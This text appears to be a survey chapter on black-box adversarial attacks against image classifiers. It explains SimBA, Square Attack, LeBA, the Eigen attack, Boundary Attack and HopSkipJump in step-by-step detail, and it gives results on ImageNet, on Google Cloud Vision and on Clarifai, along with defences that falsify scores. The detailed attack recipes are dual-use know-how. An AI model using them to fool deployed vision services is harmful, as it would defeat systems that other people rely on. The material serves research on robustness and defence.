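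The QL attack makes 50 queries before each change to the image, while SimBA changes the image after every successful query. The drawback is that SimBA takes the same size step whether a direction lowers the probability by 0.0001 or by 0.02.

High dimension is a problem for SimBA too, because it needs a longer perturbation than a white-box attack for the same effect on the score. Suppose the score is linear and all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image affect it equally. Then a perturbation made of 400 single-value steps with the right signs has √(400/150,528), or about 5 per cent, of the effect of an equally long perturbation along the gradient.

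SimBA's test for keeping a change is still in use, for example in GRS, the sparse attack of 2026.

### Pixels and waves

The basis determines what the perturbation looks like. In the pixel basis, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A step of 0.2 changes that value by 51 of 255 brightness levels, so the perturbation appears as scattered, sharp dots, similar to those of a sparse attack.

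SimBA-DCT uses the discrete cosine transform, in which each direction is a wave across the whole image. For a row of four pixels, the lowest-frequency direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which brightens all four equally. The next is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), which brightens one end and darkens the other. The highest-frequency direction is (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27), which alternates between brightening and darkening. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another thirty-second whenever it has tried them all. On one colour channel of a 224×224 image, a step of 0.2 along a wave changes a typical pixel value by only about a quarter of a brightness level.

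Guo and colleagues compared the two bases on an ImageNet photograph and a ResNet-50 network. 98 per cent of the low-frequency waves lowered the probability of the correct class when either added or subtracted, compared with 73 per cent of the pixel directions. The probability also fell faster on average with the waves. This fits the observation behind Bandits-TD that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, since a smooth wave would combine their effects while a single-pixel change would use only one.

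For a tiny step, nearly every direction should lower the probability with one of its two signs, because a slope that goes up one way goes down the other. A step of 0.2 can be large enough that the probability curves upward both ways. For example, if changing a value by s changes the probability by 0.01s + 0.1s², then adding 0.2 raises the probability by 0.006 and subtracting 0.2 raises it by 0.002. Since neither sign helps, SimBA discards the direction after two queries.

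### Results on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues used a step size of 0.2 to attack 1,000 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The table shows their untargeted results for attacks that use scores.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 |
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 |
| Bandits-TD | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 |
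| QL attack | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 |

A few difficult images raise the averages well above the medians, which were 944 queries for SimBA and 582 for SimBA-DCT. One image took SimBA-DCT only 36 queries. Inception v3 was harder to attack, and some images took more than 10,000 queries.

In targeted attacks with random target classes, SimBA succeeded on every image, averaging 7,899 queries and a perturbation length of 9.53. SimBA-DCT succeeded on 96.5 per cent of images, averaging 8,824 queries and a length of 7.04. Two earlier attacks averaged 20,614 and 13,525 queries. SimBA-DCT had a lower median than SimBA, at 4,854 queries compared with 7,038, but it needed far more on some images and failed on others, which suggests that low frequencies suit most images but not all.

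SimBA-DCT had no advantage over SimBA on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. SimBA needed 322 queries on average and SimBA-DCT needed 353, and both always succeeded.

The comparison with Bandits-TD has a serious weakness because Guo and colleagues did not hold the attacks to the same maximum perturbation size. Bandits-TD fails if it cannot change the label within a fixed size limit, whereas SimBA keeps adding steps until the label changes or it has tried 10,000 directions, which could produce a perturbation of length √10,000 × 0.2 = 20. An image that needs a perturbation of length 9 would count as a success for SimBA but as a failure for an attack limited to 5. SimBA's perturbations were shorter on average, but the average does not show how many exceeded a given limit.

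Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, tested the attacks with a common ℓ2 budget of 16.37 and a limit of 10,000 queries. They used a version of SimBA that spreads each change over neighbouring pixels, which they say works better than the original. SimBA's advantage in queries disappeared on two of the networks:

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: queries | Inception v3: success | Inception v3: queries |
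|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | 93.0% | 765 | 97.7% | 836 |
| SimBA with smoothing | 99.6% | 874 | 97.8% | 875 |

These averages again leave out failures, which Yang and colleagues argue should count because an attacker can't know in advance which images will fail. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the ResNet-50 averages become about 1,410 for Bandits-TD and 910 for SimBA, while the two attacks are nearly equal on Inception v3. SimBA still looks at least as good as Bandits-TD, but the threefold saving in queries depends on the test conditions. The budget was also generous, at about 8 brightness levels per value, so SimBA's short perturbations did not count in its favor. Square Attack, a later random search, needed fewer than half as many queries as SimBA on all five networks in this test.

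In *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2020) ran SimBA on a ResNet-50 and came close to Guo and colleagues' untargeted results. With a limit of 10,000 queries, SimBA succeeded on 99.0 per cent of images and SimBA-DCT on 98.8 per cent. The targeted success rates were lower, at 77.4 and 81.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues had allowed up to 30,000 steps, which can take 60,000 queries.

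### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image, each with a score. The list varies in length and leaves out most of the possible labels, so the attacker can't track the score of an arbitrary target class from the start. Ilyas and colleagues got round this with a variant of their QL attack that begins with a picture of the target class. They demonstrated it on a single image, starting from a photograph of a dog and gradually blending in a photograph of skiers while keeping "dog" on the list. The final image looked like the skiers, with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1, and the service gave "dog" a score of 91 per cent.

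Guo and colleagues set an easier goal but tested 50 random images. SimBA had to remove the original image's three highest-scoring labels from the list. At each step, it kept a change that lowered the highest remaining score among these three labels. The attack succeeded on about 70 per cent of the images within 5,000 calls, which cost at most $7.50 per image at the price then of $1.50 per 1,000 calls. Some earlier attacks could have cost up to $150 per image. The only earlier attack that Guo and colleagues ran for comparison, a label-only attack that also used low frequencies, succeeded on 25 per cent within 5,000 calls.

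This is better evidence about deployed systems than attacks on a classifier the researchers trained themselves, because Google built the service and the researchers knew nothing about its design. But an image can lose three labels without being misclassified, because the remaining labels can still describe it correctly. In one example, the service first labelled a picture of camera equipment "Camera Accessory", "Product" and "Hardware". After the attack, the top labels were "Weapon" and "Gun", both at 94 per cent. The change looks smaller in the full lists, where "Gun" had already scored 61 per cent before the attack and "Optical Instrument" remained afterwards, at 59 per cent.

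### Better directions from a second network

SimBA picks its directions at random, although some pixels affect the score much more than others. An attacker who has another network can use that network's gradients to choose more promising directions, then check them against the target's scores. This combines transfer with queries, and a direction that doesn't help uses only one or two queries.

Yang and colleagues extended SimBA in three stages. SimBA+ picks each pixel with a probability proportional to the size of the second network's gradient there, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.6 is three times as likely to be picked as one with a gradient of −0.2. SimBA++ also runs a transfer attack at the start and again at regular intervals. These attacks often bring the image close to the boundary immediately, and they can restart a search that has stalled.

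The third attack, LeBA, trains the second network as it runs. Each query shows how much a small change to the image shifted the logarithm of the target's probability. LeBA adjusts the second network so that its gradient predicts the same shift.

The table gives the average number of queries on successful images, with the success rate in brackets. The second network was a ResNet-152 throughout.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
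|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with smoothing | 874 (99.6%) | 875 (97.8%) | 1,516 (92.0%) |
| SimBA+ | 717 (99.7%) | 725 (98.2%) | 1,235 (92.5%) |
| SimBA++ | 187 (99.9%) | 296 (99.2%) | 555 (95.8%) |
| LeBA | 179 (99.9%) | 244 (99.4%) | 514 (96.6%) |

Most of the improvement comes from adding the transfer attack. On its own, the transfer attack fooled Inception v3 on only 49.0 per cent of images, but combining it with SimBA+ cut the average number of queries by more than half on all three networks. Training the second network saved a further 5 to 18 per cent. This training also helped on new images. After training on 1,000 images, LeBA averaged 151 queries on another 1,000 against Inception v3, compared with 183 for SimBA++.

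These savings depend on having a suitable second network. In their tests, Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-152 to help attack a closely related ResNet-50, and both networks were trained on ImageNet. The owner of a private service may have trained its classifier on very different images.

Zhou and colleagues' Eigen attack changes the basis. It uses the Jacobian of an internal layer of the second network, a matrix that describes how the layer responds to each pixel. From this matrix it computes the perpendicular directions in which a step of fixed length changes the layer most. For example, suppose an image has three pixels and the layer's two outputs are 3x₁ and x₂. A step of length 1 changes the layer by 3 along the first pixel, by 1 along the second and not at all along the third. The attack tries the first direction, then the second, and uses no queries on the third. It adds or subtracts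 each direction as SimBA does, and computes new directions after a set number of steps.

With a ResNet-18 as the second network, the Eigen attack needed an average of 383 queries to fool a ResNet-50, compared with 947 for SimBA-DCT. Its perturbations were about 17 per cent longer, which may explain some of the reduction in queries. The two networks do not need to have the same classes. On a CIFAR-10 network, with a second network trained on the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, the Eigen attack needed 95 queries and SimBA-DCT needed 437. The Eigen attack's perturbations were also shorter in this test.

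Zhou and colleagues tested how good the second network has to be by using a copy of the target with a random share of its weights set to zero. With an intact copy, the Eigen attack needed 88 queries on average, including failed attempts. With 70 per cent of the weights left it needed 195, and with 60 per cent it needed 382. SimBA-DCT, which uses no second network, needed 440. With half of the weights left, the Eigen attack needed 700 queries, made larger perturbations than SimBA-DCT and had a success rate of 92.1 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent for SimBA-DCT. A separately trained network might stop being useful sooner, because the surviving weights in this test were exact copies of the target's.

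## Square Attack: random search with square-shaped changes

Square Attack is a score-based attack like SimBA, but it uses almost the whole perturbation budget from its first query instead of adding one small step at a time. It then repaints random squares of the perturbation and keeps the changes that help, whereas SimBA never undoes a step it has kept. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*Square Attack*, 2019) designed Square Attack to use fewer queries and to avoid relying on gradients, which can mislead an attacker when a model masks them.

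### The search

Like SimBA and Sparse-RS, Square Attack is a form of random search, which Rastrigin introduced in 1963. It evaluates each change by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, while SimBA uses only the correct class's probability. Suppose a change lowers the correct class, "cat", from 0.50 to 0.45 and the runner-up, "dog", from 0.30 to 0.20, and "dog" stays second. SimBA would keep the change, but Square Attack would discard it because the margin has grown from 0.20 to 0.25.

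With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each of the three colour channels up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Add 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, according to its channel's sign.
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
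5. Query the model, and keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far.
6. Stop if the label has changed or the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Suppose a value is 0.5 in the original image, the budget is 0.05 and the initial stripe has raised the value to 0.55. Subtracting 0.1 gives 0.45, the other end of the permitted range. Adding 0.1 gives 0.65, which clipping returns to 0.55. Each step therefore sets the perturbation in the square to one of eight colours, whatever it was before. A later square can cover an earlier one, so the attack can correct mistakes.

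The side of the square is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number, where w is the width of the image and p is the share of pixels to change. For an image 224 pixels wide and p = 0.05, the side is 50 pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. The side is 35 pixels after one halving and 3 after all eight.

The attacker has to choose only the initial p, and the choice is not critical. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, values from 0.0125 to 0.4 all gave averages below 140 queries. Wang tried two other schedules for shrinking the squares, which made little difference on most networks. Painting several squares before each query made the attack slower, and with 16 squares the average on ResNet-50 rose from 78 queries to 194.

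### Moving the perturbation in ℓ2

Under an ℓ2 limit, unlike an ℓ∞ limit, all the values share one budget, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller change elsewhere. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two square windows at random, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other. If the two perturbations have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, erasing the second lets the first grow to 0.5, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5².

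Before rescaling the first window, the attack adds a new pattern to the perturbation already there. The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each weakening from its centre towards its edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape because successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes in a few places. The attack starts with a 5×5 grid of such patterns. If clipping to the valid pixel range reduces the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, the next step can use the lost amount.

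### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues base their argument for squares on convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters, for example 3×3 pixels, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A change has the greatest effect on one of these sums if it covers all the pixels under the filter. They proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square fully covers 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, a 3×12 rectangle 10 and a 2×18 rectangle none.

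This is only a rough justification. It concerns the largest possible change in the first layer, which may not affect the label. It also ignores the signs of the filter's weights. If they add up to zero, as in a filter that detects edges, a square of uniform colour changes nothing at positions completely inside it. Square Attack also fooled three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters sample pixels with gaps between them. It succeeded on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries.

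A better reason to use one sign throughout a square is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which Bandits-TD also exploits. With a shared sign, the effects of the changes add up, as in FGSM, whereas with random signs they mostly cancel. If all 2,500 values in a 50×50 square have the same gradient, a shared sign has about 50 times the typical effect of random signs.

An ablation study changes one part of the method at a time to measure how much each choice contributes. All versions below fooled ResNet-50 on every image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

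| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Keeping the changed pixels together matters far more than making the shape exactly square. With one sign per channel, the attack needs an average of 339 queries for scattered pixels, 93 for rectangles of random proportions, and 73 for squares. Starting from stripes mainly helps with easy images, since it more than halves the median number of queries but lowers the average by only a fifth. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to stripes.

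They also proved that a version of random search converges, but the proof does not cover the attack they recommend. It assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the perturbation, and a separate sign for every value in the square. Under these assumptions, the search eventually gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, though the classifier may still label the image at that point correctly. The bound on the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

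The proof fails for squares of uniform colour because they cannot make progress in some directions. For example, if the loss falls only when a checkerboard pattern gets stronger, a 2×2 square makes no progress because it always covers two pixels of each kind, and their effects cancel. (The effects do not cancel under the paper's formula for this example, (−1)^(kl), but they do under (−1)^(k+l).) The version covered by the proof averaged 153 queries, about twice as many as the final attack, so these directions seem to matter little in practice.

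### Results on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with other score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 5 in ℓ2. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets. SignHunter searches for the sign of each gradient value instead of its size.

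| Attack | Norm | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | ℓ∞ | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞ | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞ | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |
| Bandits-TD | ℓ2 | 1,486 (9.8%) | 939 (6.8%) | 511 (10.2%) |
| SimBA-DCT | ℓ2 | 651 (35.5%) | 582 (12.7%) | 452 (7.9%) |
| Square Attack | ℓ2 | 1,100 (7.1%) | 616 (0.7%) | 377 (0.8%) |

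The median on VGG-16 in ℓ∞ was one query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Wang's independent rerun of the ℓ∞ test gave almost the same averages for Square Attack (217, 78 and 31 queries). Across ten runs on ResNet-50 with different random seeds, the average had a standard deviation of only 2 queries.

A budget of 0.05 is about 13 of 255 brightness levels, and a change that large is visible. With a budget of 4 levels, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7 per cent of images but needed 652 queries on average. On Inception v3, it needed 1,013 queries on average and failed on 5.4 per cent of images.

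In ℓ2, on the images that Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and Bandits-TD all fooled, Square Attack averaged 352, 287 and 217 queries on the three networks, while SimBA-DCT averaged 647, 563 and 421. SimBA-DCT has a lower overall average than Square Attack on two of the networks, but that average leaves out the many difficult images on which it failed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SimBA's failures to its small steps, which it cannot undo because every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. After SimBA keeps 625 steps of size 0.2, its perturbation has length 5, which uses up the whole budget. If the label has not changed by then, further steps cannot help. Square Attack can keep rearranging its perturbation until it runs out of queries.

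The failure rates are nevertheless a harsh test of SimBA, which aims for small perturbations but has no built-in limit on their length. However, Square Attack was also faster in Yang and colleagues' tests, where the ℓ2 budget was more than three times as large, so its speed advantage does not depend on the tight budget.

### Beating attacks that use gradients

Square Attack can find adversarial examples that PGD misses, even though PGD uses the network's weights. The clearest case is Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where gradient masking causes PGD to overstate ℓ2 robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several ℓ2 attacks on this network. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

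| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8 | 36.0 | 12.7 |
| SignHunter | 95.9 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| SimBA | 87.6 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Bandits-TD | 80.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Square Attack | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The earlier example of a model that rounds brightness values shows how this can happen. PGD could not move from 0.49 to the boundary at 0.50 because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood, which is flat. With a budget of 0.05, Square Attack would try 0.44 and 0.54. The step to 0.54 is large enough to jump over the flat region and cross the boundary.

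The other black-box results show that avoiding gradients is not enough by itself. Bandits-TD estimates the gradient from small changes, so gradient masking can mislead it too. SimBA used a step size of 0.5 in this test, so 16 kept steps use up a budget of 2.0. At that budget, SignHunter changes each of the 784 pixels by 2/√784, or about 0.07. The network had been trained to withstand changes of 0.3 to every pixel, so SignHunter's small effect is unsurprising.

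Having less access to a model gives an attacker no advantage, because an attacker with the weights can also run Square Attack. When a black-box attack beats PGD, it shows that PGD was not the strongest white-box option. Researchers therefore use Square Attack to test defences, including as the black-box part of the AutoAttack ensemble.

Square Attack also did well on networks where PGD already worked, but it needed far more queries. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it reduced the accuracy of the same MNIST network to 88.25 per cent, compared with 88.13 per cent for the best white-box attack at the time. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 92.58 per cent, compared with 93.33 per cent for the best earlier attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to a million queries per image. That number is reasonable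 for testing one's own model but hardly practical against an online service.

A single run of Square Attack was enough to break some networks with masked gradients. Logit Squeezing is a defence that penalises large logits during training. On an MNIST network trained this way, robust accuracy was 70.6 per cent under PGD from one starting point, 5.0 per cent under PGD with 10,000 starts and 2.6 per cent under one run of Square Attack. The attack also broke a defence that averages the network's outputs over random points around the image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1 per cent under PGD but 0.4 per cent under Square Attack.

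### Chosen targets and transformers

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues had to replace the margin, which compares the target class's score with that of the leading class. On ImageNet the leading class can keep switching, so that changes to the image made against one class cancel those made against another. The targeted attack instead raises the target's probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes.

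*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on strong defences, suggests that random search may be inefficient for targeted attacks. The original Square Attack results support this in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. On Inception v3, every ℓ∞ run of Square Attack reached its random target within 100,000 queries, averaging 4,584 queries against 6,662 for the next-best attack. In ℓ2, Square Attack failed on 33.5 per cent of images, against 25.5 per cent for SimBA-DCT and 24.5 per cent for Bandits-TD.

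Another possible weakness is that the stripes and squares were designed for convolutional networks. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared Square Attack with their own attack, RIBA, on a vision transformer and two convolutional networks. Square Attack discards rejected changes, whereas RIBA stores every query and trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation would work. RIBA uses these predictions to adjust the average and spread of the random perturbations it tries, making 120 adjustments for each query to the target.

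The table gives average queries in ℓ∞, with medians in brackets. Both attacks succeeded on at least 99 per cent of images.

| Network | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 147 (67) | 107 (50) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 221 (31) | 239 (66) |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, ImageNet | 204 (102) | 311 (79) |

RIBA is clearly better than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, although Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on the same network. On ImageNet, neither attack is better overall. On Inception v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries on the most difficult 5 per cent of images, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack, but was slower on most of the others.

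Krone and colleagues conclude from the transformer's higher median that Square Attack's start does not suit transformers. This is plausible, but the networks differ in other ways, and comparing several starts on the same transformer would give better evidence. Any such weakness is small, because Square Attack fooled the transformer on 99.9 per cent of images and needed fewer queries on average than on Inception v3.

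*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes a version of Square Attack that searches a generator's latent space instead of pixel space. The latent space is the internal representation from which the generator produces an image.

### Defences that falsify the scores

Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing two margins, so a defender can mislead it by returning false scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at each query, which changes the probabilities but not the label. Suppose two classes have logits 2 and 0, and the factor is 0.5. The attacker sees a margin of 0.46. The next change improves the attack and brings the logits to 1.5 and 0, but the factor is now 5, so the margin appears to be 0.999 and the attacker discards a useful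 change. A single query with a very small factor can also produce a margin so close to zero that later queries rarely beat it.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, this defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100 to 59.6 per cent with factors between 0.5 and 10, and to 48.5 per cent with factors up to 1,000. With the wider range, successful attacks took only 14 queries on average. Most probably succeeded through the striped start and the first large squares, before false comparisons could do much harm. Adding random noise to the image was a weaker defence, leaving success rates of 75.5 to 85.9 per cent, depending on the amount of noise, and it reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

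Attackers can submit each image several times and average the scores. On a CIFAR-10 network, averaging ten queries for each change raised the success rate against the narrower range of factors from 40.5 to 55.5 per cent. An attacker who receives all the probabilities may be able to avoid these repeated queries. The random factor multiplies every gap between two log probabilities, so dividing one gap by another cancels it. The gap between the first and second classes, divided by the gap between the first and third, still falls to zero when the second class becomes as likely as the first. This would fail if a large factor made the smaller probabilities round to zero.

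Another defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), falsifies the scores without randomness. In parts of the range, it makes the margin appear to rise when it is really falling. Dashtbani and colleagues describe the same way round it as Fu, Guo and Luo do in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). After several failed steps in a row, the attacker starts to keep changes that raise the apparent margin instead of lowering it, then switches back after several more failures. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8 to 81.4 per cent, although successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries. Fu and colleagues report that the tactic reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network defended by AAA from 61.7 to 41.5 per cent. Their own defence makes the reported margin jump between a rising and a falling curve, so that neither rule is reliable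 for long.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses the network's gradients to choose false probabilities that point the attacker in a wrong direction. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's ℓ∞ success rate from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9 to 33.8 per cent on an ImageNet transformer.

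Javeri and colleagues also tried two changes to the attack against the defended transformer. The success rate was 24.0 per cent with averaging and 30.1 per cent with switching direction, both lower than for the unmodified attack. But averaging could only waste queries, because the defence always returns the same scores for the same image. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it. Like AAA and random scaling, the defence leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it does not protect against an attacker who uses only the label.

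## Attacks that see only the predicted label, and the question of real attackers

False scores can't mislead an attacker who uses only labels, but labels reveal much less than scores. With labels alone, SimBA and Square Attack would get the same answer to almost every query, so the attacker couldn't tell which changes help. Most label-only attacks therefore find the decision boundary first and then look for a point on it that is closer to the original image.

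### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, which starts with a very large perturbation and shrinks it. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the network gives a different label from the original image. A targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class. Each step has two parts:

1. Move the image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
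2. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original, and keep the result if the label stays wrong.

If the image is 10 away from the original and the second move covers 1 per cent of the remaining distance, one successful step brings it to 9.9, and 100 successful steps bring it to about 3.7.

The attack adjusts the size of both moves as it goes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways moves. It stops when the moves towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

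On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15 per cent longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini–Wagner attack's with default settings. But Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes through the network. An attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian looked to people like a tiger cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

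Boundary Attack uses no gradients, so masking a model's gradients does not stop it. Defensive distillation made FGSM fail, but it lengthened Boundary Attack's median perturbation by only 8 per cent on MNIST and 52 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai services, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities. They describe most of the altered pictures as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but most perturbations had a mean squared size between 0.001 and 0.01, or roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels per value, which people can often see.

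### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack gets little information from a rejected move. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the rejected moves to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Its attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps: it finds the boundary, estimates this direction, and moves along it into the region with the wrong label.

It finds the boundary by binary search on the line between the original and a misclassified image. Suppose the two are 40 apart and the boundary is 13 from the original. The attack queries the midpoint of the remaining interval each time:

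| Query | Distance from the original | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Wrong | 0 and 20 |
| 2 | 10 | Correct | 10 and 20 |
| 3 | 15 | Wrong | 10 and 15 |
| 4 | 12.5 | Correct | 12.5 and 15 |
| 5 | 13.75 | Wrong | 12.5 and 13.75 |

The attack keeps the end of the interval that has the wrong label, here 13.75. Each further query halves the interval. Under the paper's stopping rule, the search takes about 26 queries for a 224×224 colour image.

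To estimate the direction, the attack adds small random changes to the boundary image, at least 100 in each round. It keeps each change that leads to a wrong label, reverses each one that leads to the correct label, and averages the results. In a two-dimensional example, everything to the right of a vertical boundary gets the wrong label. The changes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) lead to wrong labels, and (−0.8, 0.6) leads to a correct one. Reversing the last gives (0.8, −0.6), and the average is about (0.67, −0.2), which points mostly to the right, toward the wrongly labeled region.

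A step in this direction moves the image away from the original, but the next binary search brings it closer than it was before the step. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the boundary is the vertical line through 3, and the current image is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original. A step of 5 to the right leads to (8, 4). The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), which is about 3.35 from the original. The nearest point on the boundary is 3 away.

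The table gives the median ℓ2 distance between the adversarial and original images for 100 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. It includes Opt-attack, which searches over directions.

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt-attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Any wrong label | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Any wrong label | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
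| A chosen label | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| A chosen label | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

A distance of 2.30 is about 1.5 brightness levels per value. Targeted attacks are much harder. Chen and colleagues say an imperceptible one on ImageNet still takes tens of thousands of queries.

On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0 per cent of images after 50,000 queries. Iterative gradient sign, which uses the network's weights, succeeded on 7.4 per cent. Another defence, which takes a majority vote over random points near the image, made labels near the boundary unpredictable, and this made HopSkipJump's binary search unstable. Stopping the search earlier solved the problem.

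HopSkipJump's random changes can be too small to work against a real service. At a distance of 10 on a 224×224 image, the paper's formula gives each change a length of 10/150,528, which works out to less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level per pixel value. Saving the images as ordinary files would round nearly all of these changes away, so an attacker would need larger ones.

### Searching over directions

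Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, gave label-only attacks a continuous measure of progress. Their Opt-attack picks a direction from the original image and uses binary search to measure the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. If the distance is 5.0 in one direction and 4.9 in a slightly different one, turning further the same way will probably shorten it further. The attack can therefore estimate slopes as ZOO does. It also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

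Measuring each distance takes many queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of them by checking only whether the boundary is closer in a new direction, which takes one query. If the boundary is 5.0 away in the current direction, the attacker queries the classifier with the image 5.0 away in the new direction. A wrong label means that the boundary is closer there. The paper reports that this reduced the total number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10.

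RayS, an ℓ∞ attack, searches only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. It flips the direction of change for half the values at a time, then for quarters and smaller blocks, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. For example, if the boundary is 0.10 away when all values go up and 0.08 away when the first half goes down instead, RayS keeps the flip and tries the second half.

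### What the missing scores cost

Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with three label-only attacks on ImageNet:

| Attack | Output used | Average queries | Average ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Label | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Opt-attack | Label | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack | Label | 30,000 | 6.34 |
| SimBA | Scores | 1,665 | 3.98 |

Boundary Attack needed 74 times as many queries as SimBA and still produced longer perturbations. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute when Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their paper. At that rate, Boundary Attack would take about 69 minutes per image and SimBA would take less than one.

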